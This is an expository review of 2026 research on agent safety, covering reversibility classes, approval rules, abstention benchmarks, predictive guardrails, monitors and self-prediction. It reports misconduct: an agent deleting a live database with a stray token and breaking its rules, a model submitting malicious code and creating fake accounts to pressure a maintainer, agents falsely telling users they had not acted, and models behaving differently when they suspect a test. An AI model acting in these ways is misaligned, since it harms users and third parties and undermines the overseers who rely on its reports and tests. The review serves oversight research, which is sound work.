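Estimating reachability between every pair of states is also difficult in large environments, because the work grows with the square of the number of states, as *Avoiding side effects in complex environments* (2020) notes. Twenty files, each either present or deleted, give about a million states and a trillion pairs. The same paper reports some success with a single auxiliary goal that the system learned for itself. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) allows any scoring function in place of learned values and adjusts β while the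 agent runs, which gives a formal guarantee on how often the agent violates its limit.

### Classes of reversibility

A cruder method sorts actions in advance by how hard they are to undo. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes, each with a default policy for an agent.

| Class | Example | Default policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Reading a file | Act |
| R1, restorable | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
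| R2, compensable at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or draw on a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Changing someone's access rights | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Publishing a message | Never act without authorisation |

An action belongs in R1 only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the agent can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An action that the system doesn't recognise goes into R4. The classes don't account for severity, so an agent still needs other limits. For example, a wrong payment that can be refunded may still do serious harm before the refund arrives.

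Undoing an action can do damage even when the undo works. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file, and then a colleague changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original file exactly but erased the colleague's work. A procedure that merged the versions removed only the agent's edit. When both had changed the same line, the procedure left the file as it was.

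The labels are unsettled. Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft labels for 536 tools. When Sufi reviewed a sample, again with AI assistance, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 were higher, meaning harder to undo. The policy also requires approval often. On recordings of 770 ordinary tasks that agents had completed successfully, one version would have required approval at least once in all but 119.

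### When to stop and ask

A machine that asks about everything is barely autonomous, so it needs a narrower test for when to ask. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives three conditions under which an agent should pause.

- Something the action requires is missing. Told to "give Sarah a bonus", the agent should ask which Sarah, how much and why.
- The agent can't confirm a fact it is relying on, such as whether its last action worked. It should make one limited check, then hand the matter to a person if that doesn't settle it.
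- The action makes a commitment or a high-impact change that nobody has explicitly approved. It should state the consequences and request approval.

The test considers the action's requirements rather than the agent's confidence, which matters because a mistaken agent may be confident. In a preliminary trial with 144 scenarios and seven model families, software that enforced these pauses blocked 87.5–91% of hazardous actions. Usability on authorised tasks was 75–92%, so the pauses also hindered some legitimate work.

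Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that current agents pause too rarely because benchmarks reward finishing the task. An agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores as well as one that checked. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured unauthorised changes, which such scores leave out. It gave 11 language models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and compared every change they made with what the user had authorised. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. The rate was 38.8% on ambiguous requests, such as forwarding "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when there were two, although the models had been instructed to ask in such cases.

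### Do agents know when not to act?

An agent could avoid every unauthorised change by refusing all work, so a fair test has to count unnecessary refusals too. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail of the request, the tools or the surroundings, and that detail determines whether the agent should act or should instead refuse or ask. The agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores zero, and choosing at random whether to act scores at most 25%.

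The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and the average was 45.7%. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks that called for action but held back correctly in only 59.1% of the tasks that did not. Only Claude Opus 4.7 did better at holding back (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%). All 17 models date from before the summer of 2026, so newer ones may do better. But models that improved at completing tasks did not reliably improve at holding back, and some model families got worse at one while improving at the other.

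In one task, a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A model that predicted only the result of the cancellation would have been correct and still left the passenger without a seat. The models should have checked the rebooking instructions before cancelling the flight.

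Where the reason to stop came up during the task, 74% of the failures happened after the model had already seen that reason in a tool's output. The models were not noticeably more careful when an action would change something. They held back correctly in 58.5% of such cases, compared with 61.8% when the task only called for a report. In 2.6% of the cases where they should have held back, they acted and then told the user that they had not. Liu and colleagues consider this the most dangerous failure because the user has no reason to look for the damage.

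### Checking the command itself

A machine can reject some commands without judging their consequences, because the commands are invalid. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a program that inspects shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, before they run. It checks that the command is grammatical, that the tool it names exists, and that the tool accepts the options given. On 9,930 commands for 482 tools, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. The first two checks alone caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms. Every false alarm came from the third check, when the list of options extracted from a tool's help text was incomplete. When the program stopped judging the most ambiguous kind of option, the false alarm rate fell to 7.0% and it missed no additional errors.

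Althoubi created four in five of the test commands by altering valid ones to make them invalid. Real agents probably make far fewer such errors. If 50 commands in 1,000 were invalid, the full checker would catch about 48 of them but also flag 95 valid ones, so most of the commands it flagged would be valid. That is tolerable if a flag only produces a warning, as Althoubi suggests for the third check.

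The same study found a more worrying error in edits to program code. If an agent replaces "lines 40–52" of a file after someone has added a line above them, it overwrites the wrong lines without getting an error message. In the tests, a one-line shift silently damaged 99.1% of files. Edits that quoted the text they were replacing failed harmlessly when that text didn't match, provided the software required an exact match and rejected ambiguous ones.

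These checks take about 2.5 milliseconds per command, but they establish only that the computer can carry out the command as written. As Althoubi says, they cannot detect a valid command that has a harmful effect.

### A deleted database

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live customer database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a test version of the software when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume was tied to the live database.

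The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups that PocketOS could see. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports an outage of more than 30 hours, during which rental firms lost access to bookings and customer records. Two days after the deletion, founder Jer Crane confirmed that the data had been recovered.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote, "I guessed instead of verifying." A language model's account of its own mistake is weak evidence of what caused it, but the events fit that description. Checking the form of the command would not have helped, because Railway's system accepted the request as valid. Calculating expected value would not have helped either if the agent was confident that the volume belonged to the test version. Crane says that the project also had written safety rules, and the agent broke them.

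A rule requiring approval before any deletion, enforced by software outside the model, would have made the difference. The case met Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's third condition because nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Under Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, the deletion would have been at least R3 because recovery needed Railway's staff. At that level, the agent would have had to ask for approval however confident it was.

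Railway could also have limited the damage. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on the company's blog, that people who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo it, while the interface the agent used deleted it immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to that interface. The token also gave access to the whole account, although Railway offered tokens limited to a single environment, such as the test version. If the token had been limited to the test version, the live database would have survived the agent's wrong guess.

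## Does looking ahead make language-model agents safer?

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had guessed the storage volume belonged to the test version of the software. A predictive guardrail could have prevented the deletion only if its forecast had revealed the volume's link to the live database and the agent or its software had acted on that forecast. Experiments in 2026 found that language-model agents often fail at both steps.

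### How errors build up with distance

If a world model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of getting ten steps in a row right, and a 36% chance of getting 20 right. To have a 90% chance over ten steps, it would need to be right about 99% of the time on each step.

In practice, one error often leads to others, so errors are not independent, but many are harmless. When forecasting a web page, a model can get the advertisements wrong and still correctly predict that a payment will go through. Its usefulness as a guardrail depends on how often it foresees the harmful steps.

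Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model catches risky actions. If 5 in 100 actions are risky, a model that calls every action safe is 95% accurate and misses every risk. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore also measured recall, the share of risky actions that a model flags. They gave seven models the opening parts of recorded agent runs and asked whether a particular action, either the agent's next one or one up to five actions later, would break a safety rule. Several models flagged far fewer of the later risks, even where their overall accuracy hardly changed. Recall did not fall steadily for every model, and Qwen-AgentWorld's held up comparatively well when the model judged the later action directly.

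These later forecasts are hard partly because the model has to guess what the agent will do in the meantime. Zhao and colleagues graded each forecast against the actions in the recording, so a model could score lower because it expected the agent to act differently.

### Advice and vetoes

In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues compared three settings that gave the forecast different amounts of control over the agent. Their example is an agent about to publish a report that still contains people's private details.

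- With no prediction, the agent may or may not notice the problem itself.
- With advisory prediction, it can ask a world model about the action, receive a warning, and then do as it likes.
- With binding prediction, a guard checks the action before it runs. If the predicted risk is too high, the guard blocks the action and returns its reasons, then checks whatever the agent proposes instead.

Each of four models served as both the agent and its own world model in two simulated environments. HarnessAudit contains digital workflows with limits on which tools and records an agent may use and where information may go. Its safety score runs from 0 to 100 and falls with each breach. IS-Bench contains household tasks with physical hazards. The IS-Bench figures below give the percentage of runs in which the agent finished the task and the benchmark confirmed that it had done so safely.

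| Model | Workflow safety: none / advisory / binding | Safe household success: none / advisory / binding |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

Binding checks raised the workflow safety score of all four models by 2.7 to 10.1 points. In the household tasks, they helped only Gemini, and GLM did clearly worse with them. Advice made little difference in either environment.

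Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. GPT-5.6 Terra's household figure fell from 27.5% to 22.0% when advice was available, although the model never requested any. So a change of about five points can arise by chance, or because the instructions mention an extra tool. The larger gains are harder to explain this way: 12.6 points for Gemini in the household tasks, and 8.3 for Qwen and 10.1 for GLM in the workflow tasks.

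Binding prediction used about 6.3 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) in the workflows and 3.2 times as many in the household tasks. It also lowered two models' scores for completing the workflows, GLM's from 85.7 to 77.3 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 89.8 to 85.2. The other two models' scores hardly changed.

### When a forecast reassures

The world model's advice did little partly because the agents rarely asked for it. They consulted the model at least once in 25–47% of workflow runs and in no more than 16% of household runs. In the workflows, they usually changed their next action after a consultation, but the recorded rate of switching from an unsafe action to a safe one was only 0–20%.

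Sometimes the forecast made an unsafe action look safe. In one run, an agent preparing a compliance report noted that filing it would be irreversible, so it consulted the world model first. The world model found no personal data in the report and put the risk at zero. The agent treated this as ruling out every danger and filed the report. The benchmark recorded a breach of a rule about access to neighbouring cases, which the forecast had not covered.

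A veto can fail in a similar way. In a household task, an agent was about to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guard blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip, but the simulated strip had no working switch. The agent proposed pouring again, with nothing changed except that the precaution had turned out to be impossible. This time the world model put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7; its explanation was that careful pouring could manage the hazard. The guard let the action through, and the run failed its safety check.

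### What corrupted forecasts reveal

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the content of the forecasts mattered. They kept the binding guard but altered its feedback, for example by deleting the explanation, scrambling its key words or replacing it with an unrelated remark about folders and documents. With the unrelated remark, Qwen's workflow safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, but its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9.

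Four of the five alterations left the guard's verdict intact, so the guard still blocked actions that the world model forecast to be risky. The result implies that Qwen's safety gain came mostly from this blocking, while the explanations helped the agent find an acceptable way to finish the task. GLM's results were much the same, but for Gemini, deleting, scrambling or replacing the explanations lowered both safety and completion scores.

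The fifth alteration reversed the verdicts too, so the guard blocked actions it considered safe and allowed those it considered risky. Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1 and its completion score fell to 13.7. Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule, so a guardrail's safety score means little without its completion score. The experiment did not include a guard that blocked the same share of actions at random, which would have shown how much of the ordinary guard's safety gain came from the agent doing less.

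In a final variation, the guard ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and reported the real result. Gemini's safety score rose to 82.4, ten points higher than with predicted results, and the model completed slightly more of its work. Qwen's and GLM's safety scores did not improve. Accurate foresight therefore made only one of the three models safer, and that model still broke rules later in its runs.

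### A perfect simulator that agents rarely used well

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues had already found in January that a perfect world model does not guarantee better decisions (*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, 2026). They let nine models that can read images choose whether to use a simulator. In the four tasks that involved acting, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its forecasts were correct. These tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole and pushing boxes onto marked squares, where a wrong push can be impossible to undo.

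Average success fell by 4 to 8 percentage points for six of the nine models, rose by 1 or 2 points for two, and stayed the same for one. Use of the tool varied widely. Llama 4 Maverick used it in 99.6% of runs and had the largest drop, from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 used it in 21% of runs, and its average success rose from 47% to 48%, though on the frozen lake it rose from 77% to 89%. When the researchers required every model to simulate before acting, average performance fell further.

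Runs with more simulations also tended to go worse. This does not prove that simulating did harm, because an agent that is already struggling may simulate more. But when Qian and colleagues had another language model classify the failures, common ones included looping and replanning without making progress.

They also noticed that agents used the simulator to confirm a single guess. They recommend simulating several alternatives and comparing the results, as the consequence engine does for robots. They tested models from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may not hold for newer agents, and they measured task success, not safety. But the habit of seeking confirmation had not disappeared by November, since it appears again in the compliance case that Zhao and colleagues describe.

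### When an agent simulates itself acting

In many agents, the same language model proposes actions, imagines the result of each one and scores the imagined results. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tested how much the imagining adds, using a text game of household tasks in which a planning program can work out the best action exactly.

At each of 1,590 decision points, a model scored four candidate actions, one of which was impossible in the current state. The researchers changed only the note attached to each candidate. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which the model chose a best action. Choosing at random would give about 26%.

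| Note attached to each action | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| The model's own prediction | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| The true result | 78.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| The result with success and failure swapped | 57.9 | 77.8 | 75.5 |

In the last two rows, true notes helped and false ones hurt, which shows that the models did read them. The models' own predictions changed almost nothing. Llama predicted success for 86% of the impossible actions, mostly by describing what the action was meant to achieve. The two larger models made that mistake only about a quarter of the time, but they tended to predict failure correctly when they had already given the impossible action the lowest score, so their correct predictions mostly repeated information already in the scores.

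The result was different over complete games. Qwen solved 81.3% of 134 games when it scored bare actions, 90.3% when it also imagined their results, and 88.8% when it was given the true results. Yet when it followed a prediction that the object it needed was in an unvisited place, the object was there only 32% of the time. A note that only repeated what the agent had last seen at each place, with no predictions, raised success to 87.3%. Chen and Chen conclude that the simulations helped by restating facts from a long history when the agent had to choose an action, which among other things stopped it from searching the same shelves twice.

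The evidence is weaker for Gemma. Imagining results raised its success rate from 70.9% to 76.9%, but the rate was 77.6% when it took its first choice without scoring alternatives. All of this evidence comes from a single game with predictable rules, and from looking only one step ahead.

If the conclusion holds more widely, a guardrail that uses the agent's own model can catch a danger the agent overlooked only if the agent had the information to predict it. The PocketOS agent would probably have predicted the deletion of a test volume, because it had mistaken the volume for one. A different model can help if it has more relevant information. Qwen's predictions raised Llama's accuracy by 5.0 points but did not improve Gemma's. Zhao and colleagues likewise found no special benefit from having a different model supply Qwen's forecasts. When one did, binding checks added only 2.7 or 3.7 points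 to Qwen's safety score.

### Judging an action unsafe and preferring it anyway

An agent that correctly judges an action to be unsafe may still choose it. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on the same situations with two prompts. They asked each model whether a proposed action should be allowed or blocked and, in a separate prompt, asked it to choose its next action from a list. The main test used 60 situations in which the action was possible but broke a stated policy, such as a requirement for consent or approval.

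Qwen3-32B correctly answered "block" but still preferred the forbidden action in 16 of the 60 cases. Mistral Small 3.2 did so in 35, and Gemma 3 27B in all 60. The researchers measured preference by the probability each model assigned to each action, so no model carried out any action.

Much of the information about danger was still present when the model switched from judging to choosing, so losing that information is unlikely to be the full explanation. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell safe cases from unsafe ones using a model's internal activity while it was judging, then applied the classifier to the activity while the model was choosing. At its best, it still ranked an unsafe case above a safe one 76–88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

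The model's judgement had little influence on its choice, however. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to push its judgement strongly towards "block". At the standard strength, this shifted the model's preference between actions at most 3.6% as much as targeting that preference directly. Training a model to recognise danger better may therefore do little to change its actions.

Writing "block" into the prompt from outside did strongly shift the models' preferences. This supports using a separate check whose verdict the agent has to read, and preferably one that can stop the action.

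### The UK AI Security Institute's replays

A more serious case came from tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. In July 2026 it was measuring the hacking skills of several models by asking them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, the agents had open internet access and the institute had disabled some safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 runs to the company's model Claude Mythos 5, which attempted 43 runs in total.

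In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), no harm resulted.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) describes simulations that replayed the situation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test, which would mean that attacking them harmed nobody. Faulty forecasting does not seem to explain all the attacks, however, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

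A model's answer to a direct question may not match whatever estimate it relies on during a long task. The same doubt applies to the two prompts in *Says Block, Still Acts*. Either way, people designing safeguards cannot take a model's correct answer about harm as evidence that it will refrain from causing it. Järviniemi and colleagues add that invalid justifications could mislead people who monitor a model by reading its reasoning. They recommend that testers treat such conduct as important evidence of a failure even when the model writes that it believes the situation is simulated.

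### Where guardrails have worked

An outside monitor can avoid several of these weaknesses. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes one that forecasts only whether an agent will reach a state that an expert has defined as unsafe, such as a household robot being out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes with the stove on. The monitor reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It then uses recordings of the agent at work to estimate how often each combination of facts leads to each of the others. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of the next state depends only on the present state.

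The chain can look far ahead without generating a long imagined story. Suppose that with the stove on, the robot switches it off and finishes safely 80% of the time, stays as it is 15% of the time, and leaves for too long 5% of the time. The probability h of eventually breaking the rule is then

h = 0.05 + 0.15h,

which gives h = 0.05/0.85, or about 6%. The monitor intervenes when the probability of staying safe, here 94%, falls below a chosen threshold.

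Wang and colleagues tested two kinds of intervention on a simulated household agent that ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warn the agent below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop the agent below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Stop the agent below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |

In this experiment, warning the agent led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than stopping it at the 50% threshold. Advice had achieved little in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, where the agent had to decide to ask for it. ProbGuard warns the agent whenever the risk is high, and includes the rule it might break and the evidence. That difference may explain the better result, though the two experiments also used different agents and tasks. Stopping the agent is still the safer choice where one violation would be catastrophic,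 if the owner can accept that most of the work will not get done.

The same method, applied to a simulated self-driving car, gave a warning before every violation in seven test scenarios. With the threshold at 30%, it raised no false alarms on safe drives. The average warning time was between 6 and 16 seconds in four scenarios, but under one second in the other three. The shortest average was a hundredth of a second, which is less time than the monitor takes to run its calculation. Raising the threshold to 70% gave more than 13 seconds' warning in six of the seven scenarios, but it also made the monitor raise an alarm on every safe drive.

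Wang and colleagues built each chain from only 30 recordings. A formal guarantee on the driving forecasts would need between 185 and 1,016 recordings. Even then, the guarantee would not cover a danger that the chosen facts leave out. For example, a monitor for PocketOS's agent could have warned of the deletion only if someone had chosen to record whether a storage volume was attached to the live database.

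## Can a machine predict its own behaviour?

An agent that looks more than one step ahead has to predict its own later choices as well as their effects. Suppose the file assistant moves a folder into temporary storage that empties automatically on Sunday, planning to copy the folder to an archive before then. The move is safe only if the assistant will make the copy.

People and other agents also need to predict a machine's behaviour. Before letting an assistant delete files, its owner might ask whether it would always check for other copies first. The answer is useful evidence only if careful and careless assistants tend to answer differently. Suppose half of all assistants are careful, and 95% of the careful ones and 90% of the careless ones promise to check. A promise raises the probability that this assistant is careful from 50% to 0.475/(0.475 + 0.45), or about 51%.

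Research on the question covers three abilities. Self-prediction is forecasting one's own actions, by any means. Privileged access is having information about oneself that an outside observer lacks, even one who has seen the same record of behaviour. Reporting an internal state is describing what is currently happening inside the network. An assistant might correctly predict, from what most assistants do, that it will ask before deleting a file. This would be self-prediction without privileged access.

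### Comparing a model with an outside observer

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues devised a test for privileged access. They fine-tuned a model (trained it further on chosen examples) to predict its own replies, then fine-tuned a second model on the same examples to predict the first model's replies. If the first model predicts its own behaviour on new tasks better than the second model does, it may be using information that the examples don't contain.

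The questions concerned simple properties of a short reply, such as its second character or whether it would be an even number. The models had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. Before fine-tuning, they did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. Afterwards, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was right about itself 48.5% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, a more capable model, was right about Llama only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Extra training data barely improved a model's predictions about the other model.

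Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 replies from another model. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%.

They suggest that the model works out its reply internally and then reads off the property it was asked about. This would explain why the method failed for longer replies. Models could not beat the simple guess when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would abandon an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", which is the kind of tendency someone deciding whether to trust a model would most want to know about. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it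 about Llama with 76.5%.

### The objection from similarity

Llama may predict its own behaviour better than GPT-4o does only because GPT-4o is a different sort of model. A fairer test would compare models that are nearly identical. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) made that comparison with 21 open models, including versions of the same model that differed only in their random starting values.

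Researchers tested models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. For each pair, they measured how much more probable a model found one sentence than the other, which shows what it has learned about the language. Separately, they asked the model which sentence was better, or whether each was acceptable. They then compared each model's answers with its own probabilities and with those of every other model. If a model has privileged access to what it has learned, its answers should match its own probabilities better than the similarity between models alone would predict.

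Song and colleagues found no such effect. A model's answers matched another model's probabilities more closely when the two models were more alike, but they matched its own probabilities no better than those of a very similar model. The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. A second experiment, on choosing the next word in a text, gave the same result.

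This means that Binder and colleagues' comparison between Llama and GPT-4o cannot establish privileged access. It doesn't refute them, because their models also did poorly before fine-tuning. Their experiment with changed behaviour is harder to explain by similarity, since the retrained GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour better than they matched the behaviour of the closely related earlier version. But they did not check whether another model with the same retraining could have predicted the change.

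Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, looked for privileged access in newer models without fine-tuning them to predict themselves. They set four tasks:

- predict a particular word, from the first to the tenth, of a reply the model has not yet written;
- predict, without written reasoning, which side of an ethical dilemma the model would choose after reasoning;
- identify which of five phrasings of a question led to a given reply;
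- write clues to a secret word that a fresh copy of the same model can solve.

Scores ranged from 38% to 60% on the first task, 54% to 70% on the second and 36% to 61% on the third, where guessing would give 20%. Every model scored above 90% on the clues, so that task revealed little. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, by a margin that chance alone would produce about 2% of the time. But the other models were not very similar to the ones they predicted, so the objection from similarity applies here too.

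When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to predict its eventual choice in the dilemmas, its predictions matched the choices it made after reasoning much more closely than its immediate answers did. But predicting the choice may just have made the model analyse the dilemma more carefully, which it could do without any special knowledge of itself. Naphade and colleagues found some support for this explanation in another model, Qwen3-32B. At one stage of its processing, the request for a prediction spread the model's attention more evenly over the text, and they suggest that this leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma.

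### Reporting what is happening inside

Another kind of experiment alters a model's internal state and checks whether its reports change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) calls this method concept injection. To get a pattern for "all capitals", for example, Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity while it read text in capitals and subtracted its activity on a comparison prompt. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, told the model that someone might have injected a thought, and asked whether it noticed one.

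Lindsey sets four conditions for a model's report about its own state to count as introspective. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes. That dependence must run through the network's internal activity, so a model that infers its state by reading its own earlier words does not qualify. The model must also represent the state as its own. Without that representation, a pattern for "love" might still make the model complete "I am thinking about..." with that word. Asking the model whether it has an unexpected thought makes this shortcut less likely, but Lindsey has only indirect evidence for the last condition.

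When Lindsey injected a concept at a suitable strength and depth in the network, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models tested, detected and named it about 20% of the time. In the example with capitals, Opus 4.1 reported an unexpected thought before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. It also described the thought as unnaturally intense, but Lindsey could not verify such details and warns that the model may have made them up.

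In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into one of Opus 4.1's replies, where it made no sense, and the model then called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's internal activity before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. It evidently used its earlier internal activity to judge whether it had meant to write the word. Its second answer was still wrong, because Lindsey had chosen the word.

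These experiments are better evidence of access to an internal state than a model's fluent description of its own thinking. But they involve artificial changes to the network, and the models failed to detect most of them. Predicting behaviour across many situations also requires much more than detecting a present state.

### Strangers to themselves

An owner deciding whether to trust an assistant needs to know its general tendencies, such as how often it gives in to pressure and in which situations. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models can predict their own tendencies. It tested nine models from six laboratories on nine behavioural evaluations, including demographic bias, cheating on tasks, lying under pressure and breaking company policies. Three of the models were run both with and without written reasoning.

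One evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, in each of many academic subjects. The model also predicted these rates. The score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates, so a model scored well if it predicted higher rates for the subjects in which it gave way more often. Llama 3.3 70B, asked directly, predicted 0% for every subject, so its predictions gave no indication of where it gave way more often.

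| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, given its measured rates in other situations | +0.19 |
| A different model, given the same record | +0.28 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| The model, given the exact questions but asked about "capable AI agents in general" | +0.28 |
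| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged, given the exact questions | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | +0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. The +0.35 for other models' predictions is slightly inflated, because averaging several answers cancels out some of their errors. Taken one at a time, each model's answers correlated at +0.27 with its own behaviour and only slightly less, at +0.25, with that of other models.

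The models did differ enough for self-knowledge to be useful. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that the share of reliable variation specific to the individual model was about 4% in a test of academic ability and about 97% in tests of whether agents follow policy. The policy tests involve long interactions, and the models saw only the opening situation, so they may have predicted poorly partly because any long interaction is hard to forecast. In the tests with a single question and answer, the models saw everything relevant but still had no advantage in predicting themselves.

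Naming the model as the subject consistently changed predictions only where a high rate of the behaviour was harmful. In those cases, models given only a description of the situation predicted a rate about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Larger models were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour directly, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement.

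### What fine-tuning changed

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. This improved the models' predictions of the behaviour in the records, which was a tendency to agree. On new categories of question, the correlation between predicted and actual behaviour rose from −0.17 to +0.72 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from +0.76 to +0.95 for Gemma 4 31B.

But the training also changed the behaviour, so a model could end up partly describing how it used to behave. In the demographic bias test, Gemma's correlation rose by 0.41, but part of that rise came from training making its behaviour more like other models' and so easier for anyone to predict. Subtracting that effect leaves a gain of 0.29. The gains did not carry over consistently to other evaluations.

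A further experiment may explain why the earlier studies seem to conflict. Blandfort and Pawar repeated the training that Binder and colleagues had used. Llama 3.3 70B improved from 45.8% to 73.6% at predicting single replies, but the average correlation for its general tendencies rose only from +0.18 to +0.19. Three other models showed a similar pattern.

They propose that the network computes something about its next reply while it processes the prompt, so training can teach it to report that. The network never computes how often it would give way across a thousand conversations. It could learn that figure as a fact, but it would cover only the cases in the training data. They have not tested this explanation by looking inside a model.

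### When a model suspects a test

An owner could test the assistant instead of asking it to predict its own behaviour. This is easy for a short reply, since anyone can run the model on the prompt. General tendencies are harder to test. When Blandfort and Pawar had a language model write new scenarios resembling the originals and measured behaviour in those, the average correlation with the original results was only +0.14.

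A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In tests described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. This need not change what a model does. In Anthropic's audits, a judge model linked internal signs of test awareness to a particular choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts. But according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect.

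*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models' responses to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests with their responses to similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured had a large effect. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions.

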